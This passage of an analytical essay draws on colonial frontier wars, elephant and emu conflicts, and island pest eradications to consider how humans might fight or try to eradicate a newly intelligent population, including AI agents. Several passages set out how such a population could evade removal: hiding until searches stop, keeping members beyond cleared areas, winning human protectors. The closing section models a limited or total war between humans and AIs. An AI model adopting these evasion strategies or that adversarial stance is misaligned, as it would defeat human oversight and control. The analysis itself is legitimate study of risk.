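| **Agreements about land** | No treaty | 18 treaties, which the US Senate rejected | The treaty of 1840, followed by disputes over sales |
| **Outcome** | Exile of the survivors | Population down by about 80% | Large confiscations, but the Māori king's movement survived |

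Māori lost almost three people for every one they killed, not much better than the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who lost between three and four. But New Zealand took more force to conquer. At its peak, the colonial side had 18,000 troops in the field against 5,000 Māori. Māori still lost land, but being hard to conquer helped them remain a people the government had to deal with.

### When settlers bargained and when they fought

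*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) proposes an explanation for why frontiers were only sometimes violent. When settlers and Native Americans claimed the same land, they chose between fighting and bargaining. The choice depended on how much they expected to lose by fighting compared with bargaining, as The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains. If one side acquired much better weapons, it had less to lose by fighting, and disputes were more likely to turn violent.

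Counts of treaties and battles give a rough measure of whether rival groups negotiated or fought. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles against them. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that two economists link the change to the standing army created for the war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to seek a peaceful deal.

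Suppose a valley is worth 100 to some settlers. They could buy it for 30 or take it by force, with losses of 40. If they had to bear all the losses themselves, they would buy it. But if the army bore three quarters of the losses, the settlers would lose only 10 by taking the valley, so they would call for the army. The country as a whole would lose 10 more than if they had bought it, and the people who lived there would lose far more.

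Fearon leaves this gap between those who gain from a war and those who suffer in it out of his theory. The gap also existed on the other frontiers. California's militias could draw on state money, and in New Zealand British regulars did much of the fighting for land that settlers wanted. A fishing company would have a similar reason to call for war on the local octopuses if the navy would do the fighting.

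A change in the ratio of battles to treaties is weak evidence for any one cause, though. Between 1840 and 1870 settlers also moved onto the Great Plains, found gold in California and got better guns, any of which could have led to more battles. The army, which the economists link to the change, could have contributed in two ways, by making war cheaper for settlers or by looking for wars to justify its own existence. A review published by the Independent Institute describes the second, saying that a standing army "needed someone to fight" after the Civil War. Counting battles can't confirm that claim, because it is about the motives of officers and officials.

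Treaties are also a poor measure of goodwill. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the US government used its military superiority to pay less for Native American land. The bargaining model predicts the same thing. If war would destroy 20% of the land's value, a tribe with a 40% chance of winning could hold out for 32% of the original value. If its chance fell to 5%, it could hold out for only 4%. The records would show a peaceful treaty in both cases. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) describes relations that avoided open war as often coercive and violent themselves.

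Without a war, a newly intelligent population could keep a fair share of the coast or lose nearly all of it.

### What came before the killing

Colonisers on all three frontiers wanted land that other people were using, and demand for it kept rising. They usually also had much more power, which made attacks seem low-risk. The people who might have restrained them were too far away, learned of the attacks too late, or depended on the settlers' support. Hatred and contempt made the killing easier, as the surveys of dehumanisation would suggest, but the settlers in Round Valley also had a clear material aim.

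Tasmania and California are well known because so many people died there, so cases like these can't show how often these conditions lead to mass killing. The half-century in which American treaties outnumbered battles suggests that demand for land and unequal power did not always lead to open war, at least while fighting was expensive for the people who wanted the land.

The equivalent of land for AI agents might be computing power or electricity. Colonisers could usually kill or drive out the people in a valley without damaging their own homes, but humans depend on the same power grid as the agents and would harm themselves by shutting it down.

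### Where the comparison fails

Colonisers had an enormous advantage because European diseases killed people who had no resistance to them, including many who never fought. Humans might not have that advantage again, since AI agents can't catch infections and octopuses would not catch most human ones. The colonial record therefore probably exaggerates how easily humans could displace either population.

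Colonisers and Indigenous people also needed the same things to live. A sheep farmer and a kangaroo hunter could not both use the same plain in their own way for long. Humans and octopuses would compete mainly over fish and harbours.

Neanderthals and modern humans could have children together, and so could colonisers and the people they colonised. Mixed families gave some people relatives on both sides and let a defeated population survive partly through its descendants. Humans can't have children with octopuses or AI agents, so a population of either that lost its territory to humans could not survive this way, and few humans would have a personal reason to defend it.

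The pattern of growth would also be reversed. Colonisers were newcomers whose numbers kept rising, while a newly intelligent population would be growing in places where humans were already established. In that respect, humans would be like the Aboriginal Tasmanians in 1803, who far outnumbered the first colonists and might have driven them out. But the Tasmanians belonged to nine separate nations and couldn't have known how many ships would follow. Humans now know what happened to the Tasmanians, and could be more tempted to attack a growing population while it was still small.

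## Conflicts with animals that learn and do damage

Unlike the peoples whom colonists fought in Tasmania, California and New Zealand, a newly intelligent animal species would start out as wildlife. People already have laws and habits for dealing with wildlife that kills, raids or breaks things, and how harshly they respond depends little on how dangerous the animal is. Elephants kill more than 600 people a year in India, yet the government pays to protect them and their habitat. In 1932, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were eating and trampling wheat in Western Australia.

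### Elephants in India

India had 29,964 elephants at its 2017 census, about 60% of the world's total. Elephants there killed 2,853 people in five years, with a high of 628 in 2023, according to government data reported by Onmanorama (2024). *Human-elephant conflicts* (2025), from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, lists 629 deaths for the year to March 2024, up from 549 two years earlier.

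People kill far fewer elephants than that. The Federal's *India lost 528 elephants due to 'unnatural causes' in 5 yrs* lists 392 deaths from electrocution, 73 from trains, 50 from poaching and 13 from poisoning. Together, these deaths come to less than 2% of the population over five years.

It's hard to tell how many of these deaths were retaliation. A wire can kill an elephant because it sags too low, or because a farmer ran it around a field to keep elephants out, and officials count both as electrocution. Excluding poaching, people could have deliberately killed anywhere from about 2% to 77% of the 528 elephants.

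The ministry has mapped 150 corridors that elephants use and told state governments to protect them. It also helps pay for fodder trees and water sources, which should give elephants less reason to leave the forest. State foresters follow the herds and warn people nearby. *Human-Animal conflicts* (2024), a reply to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, also lists faster payments and guidelines on crop damage. None of these measures aims to reduce the number of elephants.

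### Whether elephants take revenge

Many people believe that elephants take revenge on humans who have harmed them. If so, elephants should kill more people where people kill more elephants. Data from three Indian states allow a rough check. The elephant counts and human deaths below come from The Statesman's *Odisha records India’s highest human fatality amidst raging human-pachyderm conflict*, and the electrocution figures come from The Federal.

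| State | Elephants | People killed, 2024–25 | People killed per 100 elephants | Elephants electrocuted in five years, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odisha | 912 | 171 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3,136 | 61 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Assam | 4,159 | 74 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Odisha is far above the other two on both measures. The revenge theory predicts this, but crowding would produce the same pattern, because elephants that share ground with villages and power lines will touch more wires and meet more people whether or not they hold grudges. At least some of the deaths seem to have resulted from chance meetings. In one attack in Odisha, a wild tusker killed three women who were collecting firewood in a forest reserve and injured three others.

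The timing also gives the theory little support. Electrocutions across India rose from 62 to 100 between 2021–22 and 2022–23, an increase of about 60%, while human deaths rose by 10%. A proper test would follow individual herds to see whether they attack more often after losing a member and whether they target the people responsible. Without such a test, people could easily mistake accidents for revenge and retaliate.

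Odisha's rates also depend on which count of its elephants is right. The 912 comes from a DNA-based survey, but the state's own census in November 2024 found 2,103, according to The Statesman's *Odisha*. Even with the higher count, Odisha's elephants kill people at more than four times the rate of Assam's. Since official counts of the largest land animal can differ by more than a factor of two, humans would have little hope of knowing how many octopuses remained.

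### Australia's war on emus

After the First World War, Australia gave thousands of veterans land to farm, and many of them grew wheat on poor soil in Western Australia. By 1932 the price of wheat had collapsed, the subsidies the government had promised had not arrived, and about 20,000 emus were moving through the crops. That October, settlers planned a drive against the birds along a 25-mile front, as the Rotorua Morning Post reported in *EMUS IN THOUSANDS* (1932). They also asked for machine guns mounted on trucks.

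The defence minister, George Pearce, later told the Senate why he had agreed (Historic Hansard, *13th Parliament · 1st Session*, 1932). He said rifles were useless because a flock scattered after one or two shots. He lent the farmers three soldiers on condition that the federal government paid nothing extra, so the state and the farmers covered the train fares and ammunition.

The soldiers brought two guns and 10,000 rounds, enough to kill half the emus if every bullet killed a bird. On the first day they killed about a dozen. When they ambushed a large flock at a dam, one gun jammed. They tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't keep up with the birds. In the first week they fired about 2,500 rounds and killed between 50 and 200 emus, according to *Looking back* (Garner Gore, 2016).

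Pearce withdrew the guns after newspapers in the eastern states reported that few birds had died. A member of parliament called the operation "this farce", as the Auckland Star reported in *WIN FOR EMUS* (1932). Wheat farmers and the state's premier protested to Pearce that the guns had killed hundreds of birds and that thousands had come back since the shooting stopped. He sent the soldiers out again within days.

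When the second campaign ended in December, the commander, Major Meredith, claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds per bird. He also claimed that another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* quotes the historian Murray Johnson, who pointed out that nobody could have known how many birds were wounded.

Meredith's count of 986 kills is also doubtful. By early December the soldiers were killing about 100 birds a week, according to Forces News. At that rate they would have killed 400 in four weeks, or at most about 600 including the first week's kills. Even if both of Meredith's claims were true, more than 80% of the 20,000 emus would still have survived.

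Johnson thought the shooting probably made the crop losses worse, because the birds trampled the wheat as they fled. This is plausible, since DBCA's *Emu*, a guide from Western Australia's wildlife agency, attributes most emu damage to large groups walking or running through crops rather than to feeding.

Only three men with two guns fought the Emu War, so it is weak evidence of what an army could do, even though people now describe it as a defeat of the Australian army. The birds' behaviour is more instructive. Emus scatter when someone shoots at them, and that alone was enough to make machine guns uneconomic. An intelligent population could scatter on purpose, and would also know when it was safe to come back.

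### Bounties and fences

Bounty hunters killed far more emus than the soldiers did. In six months of 1934, they claimed bounties on 57,034 emus, about 58 times Meredith's total. Yet *EMUS INVADE FARM LANDS* (The Press, 1935) reported that thousands of emus were back in the crops and farmers wanted machine guns again, even though one district had already paid for more than 4,000 heads.

Writers disagree about whether the bounties worked. Garner Gore considers them the most effective measure, since people killed about 284,700 emus in Western Australia between 1945 and 1960. Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says they had little effect on the population. Both could be right. People killed a large number of emus, about 18,000 a year, but emus can lay up to 13 eggs at a time and multiply quickly after good rain. DBCA warns that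 shooting reduces emu numbers only temporarily.

Fences did more to protect the wheat, though they contained the emus rather than suppressing the population. Western Australia built its first long barriers between 1902 and 1907 to keep out rabbits, and later found that they also stopped emus well, according to the *State Barrier Fence overview* from DPIRD, the state's agriculture department. In 1976, when hunger drove a huge migration out of the interior, the fences held an estimated 50,000 birds at the edge of the wheat country, as Sexton describes.

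Containment is also expensive and has to continue indefinitely. In 2014 the state spent about 3.5 million Australian dollars, or roughly $21,000 per kilometre, to close a 165-kilometre gap in the fence, and it still has to inspect and repair the whole barrier regularly. The gap had been there for about 50 years, but a population that could draw and share maps would have used it within the first year.

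DBCA's 2009 guide describes the emu as both a declared pest and a protected native species. Landowners usually needed a licence to shoot emus.

### Wolves and orcas

People across much of Europe once paid bounties for dead wolves and wiped the species out over large areas, but legal protection later helped it return. Europe now has more than 20,000 wolves, and their numbers and range are growing, according to European Commission figures in European Interest's *MEPs agree to change wolf protection status in the EU*.

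Wolves have lost some of their legal protection because of this recovery. In December 2024 the committee that runs the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, moved them from "strictly protected" to "protected". The EU then changed its own law to match, and the European Parliament approved the change by 371 votes to 162. In *Wolves*, the European Parliament says that countries need more freedom to limit the effects of a growing wolf population. EU countries have until 15 January 2027 to put the change into national law, according to *Large Carnivore Updates* (2025) from FACE, the European hunters' federation.

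Countries may keep the stricter rules. Those that loosen them must still maintain a "favourable conservation status" (Commission statement, reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2025). In practice, this allows some suppression but rules out eradication.

A law like this would give a newly intelligent species little lasting security. It protects animals best when they are rare, and lawmakers loosen it as the animals recover, so the species would lose protection just as humans began to worry about its growth. Wolves already kill livestock, though, and nobody argued that they would one day be strong enough to impose demands on humans, so Europe's decision on wolves wasn't preventive in the sense used for wars.

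Since 2020, orcas off Spain and Portugal, which are still rare, have rammed many sailing boats and broken their rudders, and several boats have sunk. Governments have mostly responded by advising sailors on how to avoid the orcas, not by killing them. Many researchers suspect the orcas are playing, which people find easier to forgive than an attack.

### Why people put up with some animals

One explanation for these differences is that governments tolerate an animal when the people it harms have little influence. Elephants mostly kill poor villagers, while the politicians who make the country's laws don't face that danger. The wheat farmers had a premier to argue for them. They also paid little for the soldiers, like the settlers who called for the army when someone else would pay for it.

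The orcas that damage yachts don't fit this explanation, because yacht owners are rarely poor or powerless. These orcas benefit from being few, protected and widely admired. Elephants are admired too, and many Hindus associate them with the god Ganesha. The farmers in 1932 had no such regard for emus. One senator asked Pearce for a "more humane and less dramatic" method of killing the birds, but he didn't ask him to spare them.

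The law also matters, because it makes killing slower and riskier for the person who wants to do it. Legislators tend to protect animals that voters already like, so the law isn't a fully separate cause. With so few cases, most of them well known because they are unusual, it is impossible to say how much each influence counts.

Octopuses that raided fishing nets would harm people who depended on the catch for their living, and most other people would have no strong feelings about them. People would probably tolerate them less than orcas unless the octopuses were also rare. Their intelligence might make people somewhat more sympathetic, as the chimpanzee surveys suggest, but only if those people knew about it.

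### Damage without a plan

Animals also do a lot of damage unintentionally. Rats gnaw through electrical wires and weaken structures by burrowing under them. MacKinnon (*In Defense of the Rat*) guesses that rats cost people hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide, and possibly much more, though nobody has a reliable figure.

Squirrels cause power cuts when they touch the wrong parts of electrical equipment. CyberSquirrel1, a website that made fun of fears about cyberwar, collected news reports of power cuts caused by animals. Its list showed that such cuts were common, but not how common, because it missed any that reporters ignored or engineers never traced to an animal.

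This accidental damage gives a rough minimum for what the same number of intelligent animals could do if they tried, since they could pick targets such as the wire that supplies a hospital. But they might not want to. Intelligent squirrels might well cause fewer power cuts than ordinary ones, because causing one usually kills the squirrel.

### Animals that people kill as pests

Evidence of intelligence has done little to protect rats. In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church found that rats stopped pressing a lever for food when pressing it also shocked a neighbouring rat. More recently, researchers in Berlin taught rats to play hide-and-seek with a human, with tickling as the only reward. Some rats ran off to hide again as soon as the human found them. The researchers later killed the rats to study their brains.

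Outside the laboratory, people drown rats, catch them in glue, and feed them poisons that cause days of internal bleeding. MacKinnon notes that doing this to almost any other animal capable of feeling would often be illegal. One rat researcher said people put rats in a "special category of things we don't want to exist".

In 1522, villagers near Autun in France took "some rats of the diocese" to court for eating their barley. When the rats didn't appear, their lawyer, Barthélemy de Chasseneuz, argued that they couldn't come without a guarantee of safe passage past the villagers and their cats. The two sides could not agree on a new date, and the court found for the rats by default. An intelligent rat that wanted to negotiate today would have no lawyer and would face the same danger on the way.

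People might therefore start or continue killing a newly intelligent population without noticing that it had changed. If rats became intelligent, the first sign might be that traps stopped working and food stores needed better locks. A pest controller would probably use a stronger poison, as for any difficult infestation. The rats could know they were under attack for years before any human realised it was possible to make peace with them.

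## What campaigns to eradicate animals have achieved

On hundreds of islands, people have tried to kill every rat, cat or goat, and they have usually succeeded. City pest controllers, by contrast, mostly try to keep rat numbers down. The island campaigns are our best record of attempts to remove a whole population, because the aim was clear and someone usually checked the result.

Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* gives managers two ways to judge whether eradication is feasible. They can check whether anyone has already eradicated the same pest in similar circumstances, or they can work out whether the necessary conditions hold. Nobody has tried to eradicate an intelligent non-human population, so only the second method can be used here.

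### Six conditions

The usual list of conditions comes from a 1995 paper on Australian pests. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, an online version of that paper, count a campaign as eradication only if it has an end date. They treat three conditions as essential:

- People remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however few are left.
- No animals arrive from outside.
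- Every animal that could breed is at risk.

Three more decide whether eradication is a better choice than controlling the animals forever:

- People can detect the animals when they are rare.
- The benefits outweigh the costs, after discounting whatever comes later.
- The law and the public allow it.

Most campaigns fail the condition "however few are left", because hunters find animals less often as numbers fall, while the survivors have more food and breed faster. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, hunters needed 12 years to remove the goats. The survivors of each year's hunt learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and their birth rate doubled. Killing the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting.

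Animals that "arrive from outside" include those that people bring. Recreational hunters in Australia are believed to have released goats so they could hunt them. California counted 27 successful eradications of insect pests, but 15 of them targeted the same species of fruit fly.

A population can also survive because a few animals avoid the method people use. On New Zealand's Kapiti Island, workers eradicated the possums only by combining traps and poison with trained dogs, which found animals that further trapping would have missed.

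Discounting, or counting future money as worth less than money today, can make eradication look like a bad investment even when it works. In one of Bomford and O'Brien's examples, a campaign costs $16 per hectare per year for ten years and then saves $8 per hectare every year forever. Without discounting, the savings match the costs after 30 years. At a discount rate of 10% they never do, because the costs are worth about $98 per hectare today and the savings only about $31. At that rate, a government would pay only 6% as much to avoid a disaster 30 years away as to avoid one now. The government might therefore leave a slowly growing population alone until the population was too large to remove.

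Public opposition can hinder an eradication campaign, even against goats. When the US Navy tried to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which didn't work. Intelligent octopuses that could testify for themselves would presumably do at least as well in court.

Bomford and O'Brien applied the list to three Australian cases:

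| Condition | Goats, whole mainland | Rabbits, whole mainland | Foxes, one nature reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal faster than replacement | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| No arrivals | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Every breeding animal at risk | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Detectable when rare | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Worth the cost | Probably not | No | Probably |
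| Law and public allow it | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

When they wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many large attempts.

### How fast people would have to remove them

The share of a population that people have to remove each year to shrink it depends on how fast the animals breed. If 100 animals increase by 50% in a year, there are 150, and people have to remove more than 50 of them, or one third, to leave fewer than 100. Feral pigs can increase by 86% a year after a cull, so people have to remove more than 46%. Feral horses increase by 20%, so people have to remove more than 17%.

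A campaign that only just passes the threshold takes a very long time. If a campaign removes half the animals each year, a population of one million shrinks by 25% a year and falls below one after 49 years. If it removes 80% each year, the population shrinks by 70% a year and falls below one after 12 years.

Now suppose 1% of the animals are wary, their young are wary too, and people can remove only 30% of the wary animals each year. The number of wary animals then grows by 5% a year (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05) while the rest disappear.

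| Years of campaign | Ordinary animals | Wary animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 89,100 | 11,025 | 100,125 |
| 4 | 8,019 | 12,155 | 20,174 |
| 6 | 722 | 13,401 | 14,123 |
| 8 | 65 | 14,775 | 14,840 |
| 12 | Fewer than 1 | 17,959 | About 17,960 |

The campaign appears to succeed for six years, reducing the population by almost 99%. The population then starts to rise, and keeps rising for as long as people use the same methods. The ecologist Graeme Caughley wrote that most attempts to eliminate populations ended as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

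More of the same effort wouldn't help, because the wary animals would go on increasing even if people removed every ordinary one in the first year. If a slightly better method removed 40% of the wary animals each year, their number would fall by 10% a year, but getting rid of them all would still take 88 years.

A population reduced to a few animals may die out by chance, because the survivors can fail to find mates. But nobody knows how small most pest populations have to be before this happens, and one fertile pair is sometimes enough for a recovery.

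### Knowing when it is over

A campaign that has killed every animal looks much like one that has missed a few. Suppose people think it equally likely that some animals survived and that none did. They send out a team that has a 90% chance of finding survivors if there are any, and the team finds none.

If 50 out of 100 islands still had survivors after a campaign, a team that finds survivors 90% of the time would miss them on 5 islands. The other 50 islands would be clear, so 5 of the 55 islands that looked clear would still have survivors. The chance that the campaign had failed on an island that looked clear would therefore be 9%. If the team found survivors only 30% of the time, it would miss them on 35 islands, and the chance of failure would be 35 out of 85, or 41%.

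Seven weaker searches would together be about as good as the single strong one, but only if each had an independent chance of finding an animal. An animal that avoids the first camera will probably avoid the next six, so seven searches might provide little more evidence than one.

In 2005 James Russell and colleagues described a single rat that evaded capture for weeks on an island in New Zealand, even though they had released it themselves and knew it was there.

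Hunters can sometimes find the last animals in a population by using their tendency to seek company. They put radio collars on "Judas goats", which seek out other goats and lead the hunters to the remaining herd. This method fails with less sociable animals such as feral pigs, and would presumably fail with octopuses too. But AI agents that kept messaging each other might reveal which computers the others were running on.

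An intelligent population would also have a good reason to appear extinct. If it knew that humans stopped searching after a year without a sighting, it could end the search by hiding for that long.

### The record on islands

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to remove invasive animals from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. It reports a success rate of 88%, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded. Excluding reinvaded islands is fair for judging whether people can kill every animal on an island, but not for judging whether the animals stay gone. The last column below counts reinvasions as failures.

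| Animals | Successes | Failures | Reinvasions | Success rate | Rate with reinvasions counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 2 | 7 | 96% | 84% |
| All animals | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

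Even the lower figures are probably too high, because people report failures less often than successes. The islands also tend to be tiny. Half of the successful rat eradications covered about 10 hectares or less, and fewer than one in ten were on islands where people lived. Across all animals, the success rate on inhabited islands was 82%.

Still, people have become much better at eradicating animals. The first recorded rat eradication was in 1951, on a French island of 3.3 hectares, according to *Eradication of Invasive Predators on Seabird Islands*. In 1960, people in New Zealand accidentally cleared two one-hectare islands of rats while trying only to control their numbers.

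By 2018 a team had cleared rats from South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic. The project covered 1,087 square kilometres, about 33,000 times the size of the French island. Rats had infested nearly two thirds of South Georgia's coastline, according to the territory's government (GSGSSI, *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*). The campaign took a decade and cost £10 million. To check the result, a team with three terriers searched for six months, and the dogs covered 2,420 kilometres without finding a rodent, according to Mongabay's *South Georgia declared rat free in largest ever rodent eradication program* (2018).

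The methods that worked on South Georgia don't always work elsewhere. In 2021 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, and its partners used helicopters to spread bait over Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, where mice were eating seabirds and their chicks. The team left in mid-August. On 11 December a camera recorded one mouse, according to ACAP's *A mouse gets photographed on Gough Island*. Andrew Callender, who ran the project, correctly told BBC News' *Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice* that "where there is one mouse there are likely to be more mice".

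Another attempt to eradicate mice failed in 2023, on Midway Atoll in the North Pacific. Nearly all the mouse eradications of the previous 15 years had succeeded with much the same methods, and even on these two islands the vast majority of the mice died. *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where specialists tried to work out why some mice had survived.

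They found no single cause but found support for two explanations. Some mice may not have been able to eat enough bait, because slugs ate it on Gough and cockroaches and other invertebrates ate it on Midway. Others may not have wanted the bait because they preferred meat to grain, as mice on both islands had learned to eat seabirds. The evidence is thin, partly because teams expected to succeed and so collected little information that would have explained a failure.

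The campaign on Gough Island failed to kill every mouse, but it still did some good. RSPB's *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island* describes the birds' unusually good breeding season afterwards.

### Why continents and cities are harder

Clearing all of New Zealand at South Georgia's price per square kilometre would cost about £2.5 billion, which a rich country could afford. But the price would be different where millions of people live.

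Britain, a large and crowded island, eradicated two introduced rodents, the coypu and the muskrat, but failed to eradicate mink, even though mink populations grow much more slowly. Bomford and O'Brien cite the ecologist Michael Usher, who argued that coypu and muskrats were easier to eradicate because they don't travel as far as mink. Trappers cleared an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats from Scotland, but campaigns against muskrats failed on the European mainland, where the species was widespread.

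This rule is based on only three species, so it may not hold. If it does, octopuses would be hard to clear from a coast, because the larvae of many octopus species drift long distances on ocean currents.

On a continent, people can keep a cleared area free of an animal by killing any that cross its boundary. Removing the foxes from about 200 square kilometres of Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales cost $18,000. Baiting the surrounding land to keep new ones out then cost about $16,000 a year.

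The Canadian province of Alberta has kept rats from establishing themselves for decades with a control zone along its eastern border, where inspectors find and kill them. This shows that people can protect a large mainland area, but Alberta started before rats had spread across the province, so it mainly prevented an invasion rather than eradicating an established population.

Bomford and O'Brien say that eradication campaigns have the best chance soon after a species arrives, when it occupies a small area and people haven't yet got used to living with it. This is uncomfortably close to the case for preventive war against a newly intelligent population, because eradication would be most feasible when the population had done least to deserve it.

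New Zealand's Predator Free 2050 programme, launched in 2016, aims to eradicate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050, something nobody has done before. In November 2025 the conservation minister, Tama Potaka, called feral cats "stone cold killers" and said they would join the list, according to 1News' *'Stone cold killer' feral cats added to Predator Free 2050 strategy* (2025). *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), the Department of Conservation's current plan for the programme, made the change official in March 2026.

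The plan uses "elimination" to mean something between suppression and eradication: people have removed every predator from a large unfenced area, but others keep arriving. People must catch these before they breed. Several mainland projects aim for elimination. One has eliminated possums from more than 100,000 hectares of South Westland, about 0.4% of the country. Across a much larger area, including more than 1.8 million hectares of public conservation land, people are still only suppressing predators.

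The department accepts that eradication on the mainland will take decades. Its goal for 2030 is a single city free of the target predators. Its timeline to 2040 includes clearing them from at least 5 million of the country's 8.5 million hectares of backcountry.

The most advanced urban project is in Wellington, where trappers started with the Miramar Peninsula, which animals can reach on foot from only one side. In June 2026 the government promised $10 million over five years for Auckland, the country's largest city, including money for the city's first elimination project in a mainland urban area (New Zealand Government, *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau*, 2026).

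Rats are hard to eradicate from cities because helicopters can't scatter poison over gardens and playgrounds, and trappers need permission to enter private land. If just 1% of households in a city of 100,000 homes refuse, the rats have 1,000 places where nobody is hunting them. Public support for the work is unusually strong in New Zealand, where 29% of people in one survey had trapped introduced predators.

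Animals arriving from outside are also a problem when eradicating feral cats. Bomford and O'Brien thought eradication was probably impossible wherever people kept cats as pets. SPCA New Zealand, an animal welfare charity, now makes a similar objection to the government's plan, arguing that feral cats cannot be eradicated while other cats may be adding to their numbers.

Some people would probably want to keep members of a newly intelligent population as workers, as companions or out of principle. Rats survive in cities because householders don't notice them or don't bother to get rid of them, but some householders might deliberately hide intelligent rats.

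### The screwworm's return

People have cleared one widespread animal, the New World screwworm, from most of a continent, and it has since come back. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, including people. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how the US Department of Agriculture bred the flies in huge numbers, sterilised them with radiation and released them. Females generally mate only once, and if the male is sterile, the eggs don't hatch.

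Hunting gets harder as animals become rare, but releasing sterile males gets more effective. Suppose a wild population of a million males and a million females would normally grow fivefold each generation, and aircraft release nine million sterile males per generation. At first only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 500,000 females. Sterile males then outnumber wild ones by 18 to 1, and the following generation has about 132,000 females. Over the next three generations, the number of females falls to about 9,500, then 50, then zero.

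The United States declared itself free of the fly in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America. It stopped in eastern Panama because the fly was still common in South America. The United States and Panama had to keep releasing sterile flies there indefinitely to prevent the fly from returning north.

The fly broke through in 2023, and neither government has publicly explained why. Cattle numbers in the border region had roughly doubled since 2006, which gave the fly more wounds to breed in, and the factory had trouble getting good supplies. Some researchers suspect that decades of factory breeding had made the sterile males worse at competing for mates.

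The fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and Texas in June 2026. By 10 August the United States had confirmed 45 infestations. KEDT, a Texas public broadcaster, reported in *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026) that detections then fell sharply for the rest of August and September. The outbreak was not ending, despite this drop. Officials confirmed 36 infestations in October and another 104 by 29 November, bringing the total to 191, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026).

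The American campaign worked for more than 40 years, but it relied on females being unable to tell which males were sterile. Officials dye the sterile flies so that people can identify them, sometimes with the naked eye, and intelligent flies could have looked for the dye too.

### What planning would add to wariness

Animals already resist eradication without understanding it. An animal that falls ill from a little poison and recovers may refuse that food afterwards, which is called bait shyness. Some animals avoid anything new, so they never try the bait. Populations can also evolve resistance to a poison, when a few animals carry genes that let them survive it and so leave more young than the others.

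Resistance takes generations to spread and protects against only one poison, not against dogs or traps. Bait shyness develops faster, but an animal usually has to take a risk to acquire it. In most of the island campaigns, people killed the whole population before either defence mattered.

A population that could communicate would not have to wait for wary animals to outbreed the rest. In the earlier example, people removed 80% of the ordinary animals each year, and the total fell to about 14,000 before the wary ones took over. If the survivors of the first year instead warned each other, so that people could remove only 30% of them each year from then on, the population would never fall below about 307,500, and it would be back to a million 24 years later.

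This example is unfair to humans in one way, because they would also change their methods, and the population would have to learn about each new trap. The outcome would depend on which side learned faster. A campaign on a remote island may need years to plan and to get a new bait approved, so octopuses that could pass on a warning in an afternoon would have a large advantage. Warnings would not help, though, against a new method that killed all of them at once.

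Intelligence may also make animals easier to eradicate. If octopuses or apes needed many years of teaching before they could raise young, they would breed slowly. A population that grew by 5% a year would shrink if people removed just over 5% of it each year. Slow breeders would have to hide very well to keep removals below that rate, which would have little effect on a rat population.

Planning would help the population most because it could use planning to undermine the conditions that eradication depends on. It could keep a breeding group outside the area humans were clearing and send members back when the search ended. It could spread out before a campaign started, so that it was not confined to an island small enough to clear in one operation. It could also make itself useful to some of the humans whose permission the campaign needed.

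## Escalation, reprisal and the survival of hidden opponents

Unlike the animals in those eradication campaigns, a newly intelligent population could plan a response, so anyone who attacked it would have to consider how far the fighting might escalate. In a limited war, each side tries to improve its position for a later settlement and spares some targets, such as the other's cities. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely, which for humans could mean attempting eradication.

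### Why each side has to expect restraint

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for everyone but only if everyone does it. In his version, two sides already in conflict decide how to fight:

| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0.4 each | Humans 0, AIs 0.3 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | Humans 0.3, AIs 0 | 0.1 each |

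If humans think the AIs are 60% likely to hold back, a limited war is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to them, and a total war is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. If they think the chance is only 40%, the values are 0.16 and 0.18, and total war is the better choice. The two are equal at 50%, so each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

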